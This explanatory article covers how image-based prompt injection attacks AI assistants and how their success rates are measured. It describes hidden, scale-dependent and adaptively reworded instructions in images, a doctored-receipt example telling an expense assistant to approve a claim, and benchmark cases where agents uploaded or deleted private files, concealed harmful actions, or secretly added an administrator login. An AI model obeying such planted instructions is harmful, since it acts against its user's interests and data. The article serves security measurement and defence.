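# How Consistently Image-Based Prompt Injection Succeeds Against Deployed AI Assistants, and How to Measure It

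## What is a visual prompt injection, and what does its success rate measure?

A visual prompt injection is an instruction in an image that an AI assistant follows even though the user did not give that instruction. The attack depends on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text or tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run a function outside the model, such as sending an email or changing a database record. The assistant is the deployed product, which consists of a model and the software around it, called the harness. The harness supplies the standing instructions (the system prompt), handles files and images, offers the tools, sets permissions, applies filters and may ask the user to confirm an action.

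Suppose an employee uploads a photo of a restaurant receipt to a company's expense assistant and asks for the total. The employee has not noticed that someone added a line below the tax, in the same typeface as the rest, instructing any software that reads the receipt to mark the claim as approved. Asking for the total is the benign task, the legitimate request that the injected instruction competes with. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for language-model applications, includes a similar example, in which a malicious prompt is embedded in an image that accompanies harmless text. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) counts receipts among the images that AI agents now routinely interpret. In its threat model, the attacker controls only the image, not the system prompt, the tools, the chat history or the user's question.

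### From the file to the action

The harness may convert or compress the photo before sending it to the company that runs the model. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide and OpenAI's guide to image input, the companies' models receive no file metadata. An instruction in a photo's caption field therefore has no effect unless the harness extracts it and passes it on as text.

Then the provider may shrink the picture, so small print that is legible to one model can be illegible to another. Anthropic's models process an image in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, with a limit of 4,784 patches for Claude 4.7 and later models and 1,568 for the rest. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives an example similar to the receipt, an A4 page scanned at 1075 by 1520 pixels. The page needs 2,145 patches, so a model with the lower limit receives it at 924 by 1307 pixels, while a model with the higher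 limit receives it at full size. With OpenAI's models, the developer chooses a level of detail. GPT-6 Astra's lowest level fits every image into 512 by 512 pixels, which would leave the same page about 362 pixels wide, while its default level would not shrink the page. Google's *Media resolution* describes a comparable setting for Gemini, adjustable for each image in a request.

Next, an image encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers, which the language model takes in alongside the system prompt and the employee's typed question. The added line and the question are now part of one input, and whether the model treats the line as an instruction or as part of the document depends largely on its training. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may get less practice at following instructions in images than in text, which would make them more likely to treat the line as content.

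If the model follows the instruction, it must still produce something that the harness can run. A tool call needs the exact function name and the right arguments, and a single spelling error can make it fail. The harness then checks whether the assistant has permission to approve claims. It may also filter the call or ask the employee to confirm it ("Approve this claim?"). The record changes only after these steps. All these stages are part of what testers call a configuration, which is one fixed combination of model version, harness version, settings, tools and permissions. Changing the level of image detail creates a different configuration, even if the product keeps its name.

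### What the attacker puts in the picture

People can read the line on the receipt if they look. For *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) built 306 test cases with similarly visible instructions, placed in pop-ups, chat messages and emails on imitations of shopping, travel, news, email and messaging sites. They concede that a person would usually spot such an instruction, but their attack assumes that no one is watching because the user has handed the task over.

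An attacker can also hide the text from people, for instance by printing it very small or in a colour close to the background. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, generated textured scenes whose embedded instruction becomes recoverable when software shrinks the picture. They counted an attack as successful if a model did not report the instruction from the 512-pixel image but did report it from a 64-pixel copy. On average, four commercial models met this criterion for 58.75% of 300 images. It covers only what models report, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim that people cannot see the text. The 64-pixel copy is a stress test, far smaller than the sizes in the previous paragraphs. At 336 pixels the average fell to 5.60%.

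The remaining method uses no text. The attacker computes changes to the pixel values that push a model towards a chosen output. This requires the model's weights, which companies keep secret for their commercial models, so the attacker optimises the image against an openly available model and hopes that it works on others. Chen and colleagues tried three attacks of this kind on six models. Two never succeeded, and the third induced the wanted tool call in at most 10% of cases. They suggest that the number of possible outputs explains the low success rates. An image classifier with K labels has only K possible outputs, so a change in roughly the right direction may be enough to alter the label. A language model with a vocabulary of N tokens has N<sup>L</sup> possible replies of length L, and a working tool call has to match its target almost exactly.

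In the same study, readable text succeeded much more often when Chen and colleagues used an adaptive attack, in which another AI model reworded the added line based on the target's replies. This attack obtained the exact tool call for 47% of goals against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and for 85% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each goal allowed up to 50 rounds of 32 candidate wordings, so these figures measure how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, not how likely one doctored receipt is to work the first time.

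### Whose instruction it is

Now suppose the employee is the dishonest one. He asks the assistant to write him a fake receipt, it refuses, and he puts the request into an image to try to get past the refusal. This is a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get around restrictions that the developer has set on the model's output, whereas in an injection a third party works against the user.

The terminology is not settled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", in which the attacker is the system's primary user. It says indirect prompt injection depends on the attacker's ability to modify outside material that the system takes in at runtime, as in the receipt example. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the software developer Simon Willison objected in January 2024 that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy wrongly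 filed jailbreaking under prompt injection. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) also divides injections into direct and indirect ones, and treats the image as another carrier for malicious instructions.

The distinction affects success rates because the two attacks face different obstacles. A jailbreak has to overcome a refusal but doesn't compete with another task, whereas an injection has to displace the employee's question or attach itself to it. The action an injection requests may also look ordinary, since an expense assistant may well approve claims as part of its job. Similarly, Cao and colleagues point out that developers built guard models, the separate filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, mainly to stop harmful content such as bomb-making instructions, and that a malicious task mimicking a normal operation contains none.

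Chen and colleagues complain that many earlier studies of attack images left out the user's prompt, made it generic or let the attacker write it, so the image's instructions had no competing request to override. A high success rate in such a test gives the expense department little information about how often attacks hidden in its receipts would succeed.

### Counting a success

The doctored receipt can also succeed to different degrees. The model may recover the words of the added line, and the assistant may mention them in its reply. The assistant may also act on the line by issuing the tool call, and the action may then complete, so that the claim is approved. Cao and colleagues distinguish some of these outcomes in their benchmark by reporting both an attempted rate and a success rate, each as a share of all attack samples.

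Success rates can differ greatly depending on whether success means reporting the hidden instruction or acting on it. Zhao and colleagues placed their images in web pages and tested two agents on them, one running on Gemini 3 Flash and one on GPT-4o. The Gemini agent explicitly reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases and the GPT-4o agent in 30.33%. They took an action that served the attacker in 4.00% and 3.67% of cases, respectively. Baseline images produced such actions in 2.33% and 1.67% of cases, so the attack added less than those rates suggest. If each of the 300 cases ran once, the Gemini agent served the attacker in 12 runs with the attack images and 7 with the baseline images.

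A run can reach a higher rung without meeting the lower ones. Some GPT-4o runs on the baseline images ended in a harmful action without any explicit report of the instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of injections that tamper with the user's task, handles such cases by counting a run as "followed" if the attacker's content ends up in the targeted tool call, even when the model's reasoning never refers to the planted text. A mention is also not always a step towards harm, since an assistant that tells the employee about a suspicious line on the receipt has done what its designers would want.

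Testers must also decide how to count attempts that fall between failure and full success. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports 14,560 runs with injected text, not images. The attack fully succeeded in 5.6% of them and partly succeeded in 2.0%. In another 21.6%, the planted content reached the model but the attack did not succeed even partly, and 68.4% ended in an explicit refusal. These figures depend on the judge, which is the rule, person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Judges make mistakes, and a second judge put partial success at 7.3% for the same runs.

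The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. If an added line tries to make the assistant report a wrong total, the attack needs only a reply, not a tool call. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for injections in web content, separates such answer-only goals from goals that require a change in an application. With up to 64 attempts per task, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 40.57% of the answer-only goals and 7.90% of the others. Some tests set a stricter condition for success. The public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) counted an attack only if the agent carried out the harmful action and met set criteria for concealing it.

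The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, where an attempt is one run of one image with one benign task on one configuration. This definition leaves much open, as a hypothetical test shows. The company's security team prepares 20 receipts, each with its own added instruction, and runs each receipt ten times on the same configuration. To avoid real damage, the team uses canary goals, which are harmless, unmistakable actions that stand in for harmful ones. In this test, each instruction is to write a made-up code into the claim's notes field.

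| Outcome | Runs, out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The logs show that the model recovered the line's words | 170 | 85% |
| The reply mentions the line | 90 | 45% |
| The model issues the tool call | 24 | 12% |
| The code appears in the notes field | 6 | 3% |

Any of the four percentages could be reported as the attack's success rate. The confirmation step stopped 18 of the 24 calls, which lowered the rate from 12% to 3%, so the 12% describes the model under this harness and the 3% describes the whole product with an attentive user. The rate also depends on the denominator. Of the 170 runs in which the model recovered the words, 24 (14%) led to a call.

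Suppose further that the six completed actions came from four of the 20 receipts. Then 20% of the attacker's goals succeeded at least once. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which uses jailbreaks as its running example, points out that published ASRs usually measure this share of goals, although the name suggests a share of attacks. The per-attempt rate is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and the k-attempt rate is the probability that at least one of k attempts at the same goal succeeds. In the invented test, the estimates are 3% for the per-attempt rate and 20% for the k-attempt rate with k = 10.

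### Getting the same result again

Repeatability is agreement between runs of the same image on the same configuration. One of the four successful receipts might have worked in only three runs out of ten, which would make it a real vulnerability with poor repeatability. Reproducibility is agreement when another team or another configuration repeats the test. For example, a second team might photograph the same receipts with its own phones and upload them through its own copy of the assistant. If its results differ, the cause may lie in any stage of the path described above.

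An attack transfers when an image developed against one assistant also succeeds against another. The transfer rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Chen and colleagues sent images they had optimised against Claude Opus 4.7 to Gemini 3.1 Pro and reported transfer rates of 39% and 46%. The lower figure is the number of successes divided by all 100 goals. The higher figure is consistent with dividing by the 85 goals that a direct attack on Gemini had achieved, although they describe it as the share of images successful against Claude that also worked on Gemini. Transfer can also be more common in one direction than the other. In the public competition, attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on others in 44–81% of cases, whereas attacks found on the weaker models seldom worked on the stronger ones.

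## How far do success rates differ between assistants?

When testers run the same attacks on several assistants, the success rate against the most vulnerable is often at least ten times the rate against the least vulnerable. One model's rate can vary just as much between tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed the attacker's task in 96.5% of cases when Cao and colleagues tested it on an imitation of Amazon. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, it carried out the harmful action in only 1–3% of attempts. A gap between two assistants may therefore come from the models, or from the task, the attacker and the scoring.

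### Eight agents on five imitation websites

Cao and colleagues tested eight agents on their benchmark, VPI-Bench, in 2025. Developers have since released several newer generations of these models, so the success rates are out of date, but they still show how much success depends on the model and on the website.

Two of the agents ran Claude models in Anthropic's computer-use framework, which lets a model operate a whole machine, including its files and command line. The other six ran in Browser-Use, an open-source framework that works only in the browser. On the three sites with pop-ups, the user asked the agent to find cheap glasses (Amazon), book a cheap hotel (Booking.com) or summarise the news (BBC News). On Messenger and the email client, the agent handled the user's messages. Typical malicious tasks were uploading a private file, entering its contents in a form or deleting it.

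The attempted rate is the share of cases in which the agent took any step towards the malicious task, and the completed rate is the share in which it finished every step. Both are averages over three runs.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7, computer use | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Sonnet 3.5, computer use | 5.6 / 4.4 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 |
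| GPT-5, Browser-Use | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 100 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |
| GPT-4o, Browser-Use | 100 / 87.7 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 49.1 | 66.7 / 60.0 | 45.0 / 40.0 |
| Sonnet 3.7, Browser-Use | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Browser-Use | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 84.2 | 86.7 / 73.3 | 56.7 / 46.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Browser-Use | 100 / 73.7 | 98.3 / 86.0 | 100 / 87.7 | 63.3 / 53.3 | 50.0 / 30.0 |
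| DeepSeek V3, Browser-Use | 100 / 79.0 | 100 / 75.4 | 100 / 82.5 | 80.0 / 70.0 | 56.7 / 41.7 |

*Attempted / completed rates, in per cent of test cases.*

In computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was more vulnerable than the older Sonnet 3.5 on the pop-up sites. Across 60 Amazon cases run three times each, Sonnet 3.5 attempted the malicious task in 10 of 180 runs (5.56%) and completed it in 4.44%, while Sonnet 3.7 attempted it in 86 runs (47.78%) and completed it in 31.67%. Cao and colleagues found that Sonnet 3.5 recognised the attack much more often, in 64.4% of Booking cases against 16.7% for Sonnet 3.7. On Email, Sonnet 3.5 did slightly worse, but Sonnet 3.7's attempted rate there had a standard deviation of 13.9 percentage points across the three runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

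The gap between attempted and completed attacks partly reflects the agent's skill. GPT-4o attempted the malicious task in 94.7% of BBC cases and completed it in 49.1%. Cao and colleagues also tested UI-TARS, a small open model trained to operate graphical interfaces. It attempted 78.95% of the Amazon tasks but completed none, because it misclicked and hallucinated interface elements. By completed attacks alone, it would be the safest agent in the study, but a more competent successor could complete more attacks without attempting any more of them.

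Sonnet 3.7 was tested in both frameworks, and which one had the higher success rate depended on the site. On Amazon, it completed 31.7% of the malicious tasks in computer use and all of them in Browser-Use. On Messenger, it completed 46.2% in computer use and 16.7% in Browser-Use. Cao and colleagues see the lower computer-use rates on the pop-up sites as a sign that Anthropic's built-in defences work to some degree. However, many of the malicious tasks need access to the local machine, so computer use was tested on more cases than Browser-Use (60 and 19 on Amazon, 13 and 10 on Messenger). The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the framework from that of the tasks.

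The Browser-Use rates also measure more than image-based injection, because agents could read the injected text in the page's HTML as well as on the screen. DeepSeek V3, a text-only model, attempted the malicious task in every Amazon, Booking and BBC case. The two computer-use rows are better evidence about instructions in images, since those agents work from screenshots.

### Thirteen models and 464 attackers

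Gray Swan, an AI security company, organised the three-week competition with support from several developers and from the UK and US governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (about 12,000 attempts) to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 19,600 attempts). Anthropic, whose model had the lowest rate, had proposed the competition, but participants saw the models under random names, so they could not single out a brand.

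The overall ranking mainly reflects how well the models resist text-based attacks, because only 8 of the 41 scenarios had the agent work from screenshots. In those 8, the attacker's text appeared in places such as sidebars or advertisements on imitation dashboards and booking systems. Three of the models could not process images and skipped these scenarios. The other 33 scenarios were text-based, with 18 involving tool calls and 15 involving coding.

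In the screenshot scenarios, the average attack success rate was 3.13%, compared with 4.82% for tool use and 2.51% for coding. Rates still ranged from 1.1% for Opus 4.5 to 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models were more vulnerable in the screenshot scenarios than in tool use, where their rates were 0.6% and 8.9%. The organisers write that tool use was the weakest setting for every model except Opus 4.5, but their own figures show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was also an exception.

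Some of the difference between the two models comes from the concealment requirement, which applied in most scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment criteria in about 53% of those, which gives its 8.5% success rate. Opus 4.5 met the criteria in 23.7% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, so its 0.5% success rate implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate is 17 times that of Opus when concealment is required and about eight times when it isn't. The gap is smaller still when counted by scenario. In the main rounds, at least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13.

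The test conditions differed from those of a deployed product. The organisers switched off the providers' filters and, for most models, the extended reasoning that a model can do before it answers. Attackers could read the preceding conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger. The organisers therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. They also write on the Gray Swan site that 0.5% is a serious risk for agents that process thousands of external inputs a day. But that rate was measured on hostile inputs, and it doesn't apply to all the inputs an agent processes, because most documents that reach an assistant contain no attack.

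### Free attackers and fixed attacks

When people choose their own attacks, the success rate depends on what they type. Participants could switch between models and scenarios, try half-formed ideas, revise an attack after seeing the agent's response, and submit only promising results for judging. The success rate was 3.2% across all attempts, including those never submitted, and 12.8% across submissions alone (8,648 of 67,634). The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so their skills and habits shaped the result.

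When a benchmark uses a fixed set of images, as VPI-Bench does, every assistant receives the same inputs, so the attackers' effort is the same for every model. How high the success rates are then depends on how the testers chose the images. Fixed attacks also don't adapt when an assistant resists, so an assistant trained against familiar attacks can score well and still be easy for a determined person to fool.

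The organisers' re-run shows how much this choice matters. They ran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model on all the models. The attack success rate for Opus 4.5 rose from 0.5% to 2.5%. The rates for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier were 53% and 51%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45%, although Gemini had been the weakest by a wide margin against attackers working freely.

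Higher rates were expected because the selection had removed the failed attacks. The mix of attacks also affected how the models ranked. The organisers took 344 attacks from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from successes against Opus 4.5, and they tested each model on all the attacks, including those found on that model. About 67 attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in the re-run. At least half of the attacks found on Claude models worked again on the same model, so 22 or more of the 67 were probably found on Opus 4.5 itself. If so, attacks found on other models succeeded against Opus 4.5 at most about 1.7% of the time.

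### What developers publish

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures. One test of browser agents gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and measured the share of attacks that succeeded. Without safeguards, the rate was 8.0% for Opus 4.5, 12.0% for Haiku 4.5 and 13.8% for both Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. With Anthropic's improved safeguards, it fell to between 1.4% and 2.4%. The models' rates differed by less than a factor of two, while the safeguards cut each model's rate by a factor of five to seven.

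The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan benchmark that also tested Opus 4.5. A single very strong attack succeeded in 4.7% of cases, and the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

| Test of Opus 4.5 | Unit counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Attempts by human attackers | 0.5% |
| Public competition | Scenarios with at least one success | 35.1% |
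| Re-run of 2,679 attacks | Attacks that had beaten some model | 2.5% |
| Earlier Gray Swan benchmark | One attempt | 4.7% |
| Earlier Gray Swan benchmark | At least one success in 100 attempts | 63% |
| Anthropic's browser test, no safeguards | Attacks by an adaptive attacker | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, improved safeguards | Attacks by an adaptive attacker | 1.4% |

Even without the two rows that count at least one success, the rates run from 0.5% to 8.0%, nearly the whole range the competition found across its 13 models.

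For newer models, Anthropic uses a benchmark it developed with Gray Swan and the two government institutes. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that it covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, with 1,130 attacks, and that it replaced a test on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) includes results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tests and risks. An attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

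Anthropic is grading its competitors here. In the same month, July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the common robustness evaluations. Both companies may be right about the tests they chose, but their reports give very different impressions of GPT-5.6 Sol. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, says OpenAI reported a robustness score of 97.13% against indirect injection for the later GPT-6 Sol. If robustness is the share of attacks that fail, about 2.9% succeeded. That is close to Opus 5's 2.0%, but the two are comparable only if the attacks and the number of attempts were similar.

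Gray Swan now runs its own tests on models from many developers. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results, uses attacks from the company's competitions and keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in late 2026, prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks in 2.3% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates than Google's. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

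None of these figures isolates attacks carried by images. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports its gains under coding, computer use and browser use. VentureBeat describes a similar breakdown for Opus 4.6, by type of environment, number of attempts and safeguards. A browser agent can receive the same instruction as pixels, page text or both, so its success rate doesn't measure image attacks alone. These breakdowns are consistent with the claim that no developer reports image-borne attacks separately, but they do not prove it. System cards are long (the one for Opus 4.6 has 212 pages), and a newer one may include a separate image figure.

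### InkJect and other vendors' claims

In July 2026 DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells AI security software, announced a vulnerability it calls InkJect. The attacker hides instructions in an image in a public code repository, and a model that consults the repository while building a feature follows them. In the one test DeepKeep describes, a developer asked for a basic information page, and the model also added a member login with administrator credentials without telling the developer.

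DeepKeep names GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible and states that success rates varied between models. Its release gives no rates, number of attempts or success criterion, so it can't be used to rank even those four. DeepKeep also claims that it manipulated models through images when the same models would have refused the attack as text. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' suggestion about models' training, and deciding which is right would require success rates for the same instruction given as text and as an image. The release is also unreliable on the research background, describing the academic literature as little more than one paper when the competition's organisers cite five on attacks through images and other non-text inputs.

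*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from another vendor, PromptArmor, claims that no other known benchmark has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan reported a 2.5% success rate against the same model, which contradicts that claim.

### Which rankings hold

Until the first half of 2026, Claude models resisted attacks better than Google's in most comparisons, including the competition, the re-run of fixed attacks, and Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacks with readable text in images. The pattern also appears outside Gray Swan's tests. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a page collating results from a May 2026 benchmark, lists attack success rates of 10.7% for Opus 4.6 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For an image attack by Ding and colleagues (2026), Wizwand lists 8% for Claude 4.5, 56% for GPT-5 and 79% for Gemini 2.5, but that test used image captioning with a loose success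 criterion and involved no harmful action. VPI-Bench is an exception, since Sonnet 3.7 in Browser-Use did worst of all on Amazon, though best of its group on Messenger.

Google's models have since caught up. The same 2,679 attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by late 2026 Gemini 4 ranked first on Gray Swan's list. A ranking of companies can therefore go out of date within a year.

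Smaller differences are less consistent across tests. In the competition, the GPT models had notably lower attack success rates than Moonshot's Kimi K2, but on LivePI the newer Kimi K2.5 had a lower rate than GPT-5.3-Codex (16.6% against 27.2%). Haiku 4.5 had a slightly higher rate than Sonnet 4.5 in the competition (1.3% against 1.0%) but a slightly lower one in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of the three in both.

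Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, were generally more vulnerable than closed ones in both the competition and the tracker, though Kimi K2.5's result on LivePI was an exception. A model's general ability is a poor guide to its vulnerability. In the competition, the correlation between the attack success rate against a model and its score on a test of graduate-level science questions was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, yet attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

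### The model or the task

In the competition, success rates varied far more between models than between types of work. The average rate differed by a factor of about two between tool use and coding, and by a factor of 17 between the strongest and the weakest model. In VPI-Bench, by contrast, a single model's results varied widely by site. In computer use, Sonnet 3.5 never completed the malicious task on the BBC site but completed it in 51.3% of cases on Messenger.

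The design of the malicious tasks probably explains much of the contrast. The competition's organisers made every harmful action resemble what the agent was already doing, such as marking an email as read while sorting the inbox. In VPI-Bench, some malicious tasks fitted the user's request, such as sending something while answering messages, and others did not, such as uploading a file while summarising the news. Cao and colleagues tested the effect of this fit on the email site with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent attempted the malicious task in 96.67% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails and in 16.67% when the user had asked for a summary. The 56.7% in the table for that model and site is the average of the two.

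Anthropic's own figures also vary widely with the environment. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, while a single attempt in a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate in the graphical interface was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Success rates are hard to compare across model versions, even in the same type of environment. VentureBeat reports that single attempts by an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in coding environments 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards. The increase from 0% for the earlier Opus 4.6 could be due to a weaker model, a stronger attacker or a less constrained environment. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% rate for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. That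 test used Anthropic's own software, so another company's browser agent built on Opus 5 could have a higher rate.

The closest published comparison for the expense assistant is the email test. An assistant that approves claims as part of its job resembles the agent that replies to emails, while one that only adds up totals resembles the agent that summarises them. Changing the assistant's job from adding up totals to approving claims could raise the injection success rate more than changing its model would.

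## Do published attacks still work when other people repeat them?

Published image attacks usually succeed far less often when another team repeats them on newer models with a realistic task. One attack was originally reported to succeed 79–81% of the time against Gemini 2.5. When Chen and colleagues used it to try to trigger a tool call, it succeeded in 10% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A failed repeat doesn't show that the model is safe, because an attacker who adapts the attack to the new model can often recover much of the lost success rate.

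### 100 documents and two kinds of goal

Chen and colleagues took 100 images from DocVQA, a public collection of document images paired with questions. The user asks a factual question about the page.

They tested two goals. In the tool-call test, the system prompt describes one of 100 tools taken from the AgentDojo and InjecAgent benchmarks and tells the model to call it only if the user's request explicitly requires it. The attack succeeds only if the model calls that tool with exactly the arguments the attacker chose. A reply that describes the call or writes it as program code counts as a failure. In the private-data test, the system prompt contains details about an invented person and asks the model not to reveal them. The attack succeeds if the reply contains the detail the attacker wanted.

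The six targets were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three open-weight models. Chen and colleagues re-ran two published attacks that alter pixels, Agent-Attack from 2024 (which they call ARE) and CoTTA from 2026. Both work only on images of a fixed, low resolution. To test whether resolution was the obstacle, they built a third pixel attack, TransferEns, on newer open models that accept larger images. For the last attack, they had an AI model phrase each goal as a plain-language instruction in the style of VPI-Bench, then printed the instruction on the page.

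| Attack | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Attack | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CoTTA | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 10 / 0 |
| TransferEns | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Plain-language text | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 18 / 0 |
| Chen and colleagues' own attack | 47 / 90 | 47 / 99 | 85 / 99 |

*Tool-call / private-data goals achieved, in per cent of 100 goals each.*

The open-weight models resisted the pixel attacks equally well but resisted printed text less consistently. On Qwen3-VL-32B, the plain-language instructions never produced the right tool call but extracted the private detail in 53% of cases.

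The re-run has two weaknesses. Chen and colleagues were presenting a rival attack, so they had an interest in the older ones doing badly. They also do not report first reproducing the published success rates on the original models, so a success rate of zero could mean either that the attack no longer works or that their copy of it was faulty.

The plain-language row only loosely repeats VPI-Bench, where agents worked through a website over many steps. GPT-5's 96.5% on the imitation Amazon site and GPT-5.5's 9% here come from different tests, so the gap doesn't mean either figure is wrong.

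### What the original CoTTA rates counted

CoTTA is an attack that combines small pixel changes with a faint text overlay. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four commercial models with two tasks. In the first, the model had to caption a photo, and the attacker wanted it to recommend a web search instead. In the second, the model had to answer a science question, and the attacker wanted it to reply that none of the options was right.

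| Developer | Original target | Captions | Questions | Re-run target | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 53% | 58% | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 79% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 | 7% | 2% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

*The two middle columns give Ding and colleagues' rates under their stricter criterion, and the last column gives Chen and colleagues' re-run.*

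Ding and colleagues say that their stricter criterion requires the exact target sentence, but they counted a reply as a success if a judge model scored its similarity to the target above 0.3. On the GPT-5 captions, the average similarity across all replies was 0.249. Even if every failed reply scored zero, the 53% that succeeded would have averaged only about 0.47. A partial match isn't enough for an attack that needs an exact tool call, such as one on an expense system.

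The loose threshold made much less difference in the question test. GPT-5's average similarity there was 0.576, almost the same as its 58% success rate, which suggests that the successful replies matched the target nearly perfectly. The user had also asked a real question, so neither loose scoring nor a missing benign task can explain why CoTTA went from 58% on GPT-5 to 0% on GPT-5.5. The newer model and the different target may each explain part of the fall. "None of the above" is short and a believable answer to a multiple-choice question, whereas a tool call is long, has to be exact and is unrelated to what the user asked.

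Ding and colleagues also repeated their caption test on 1,000 images instead of 100. The rate fell from 74% to 64.7% on GPT-4o and from 81% to 73.2% on Gemini 2.5, and it rose from 53% to 54.4% on GPT-5. The rate can therefore change by about nine points even when the same team repeats its own test with more images, but a fall from 79% to 10% needs another explanation.

### Newer models, a competing task and a stricter criterion

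Chen and colleagues changed the models, the task and the criterion at once, so their results can't show how much each change contributed. Other studies give some idea.

Developers can train a model against an attack once it is public. An early example is *GCG*, a text jailbreak. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), its success rate on GPT models fell to about 5% after the release of the attack prompts, probably because of safety patches. But newer models are not always safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection against AI agents, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5, 12.6% on its successor GPT-5.4, and 8.4% on the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The highest rate, 41.9%, was on a recent model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Newer Claude models can explain little of the CoTTA gap, because the attack already barely worked on Claude 4.5.

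A competing task from the user probably affects an attack's success a good deal, though no one has measured this by adding a user's question to an otherwise identical attack. *Image-based Prompt Injection* reported success rates of up to 64% on GPT-4-turbo, but Chen and colleagues point out that this test had no competing user task. CoTTA's caption test falls between having no user task and having a competing one. Asking for a description of a picture invites the model to mention any text it detects, so an injected sentence doesn't have to displace much of the answer.

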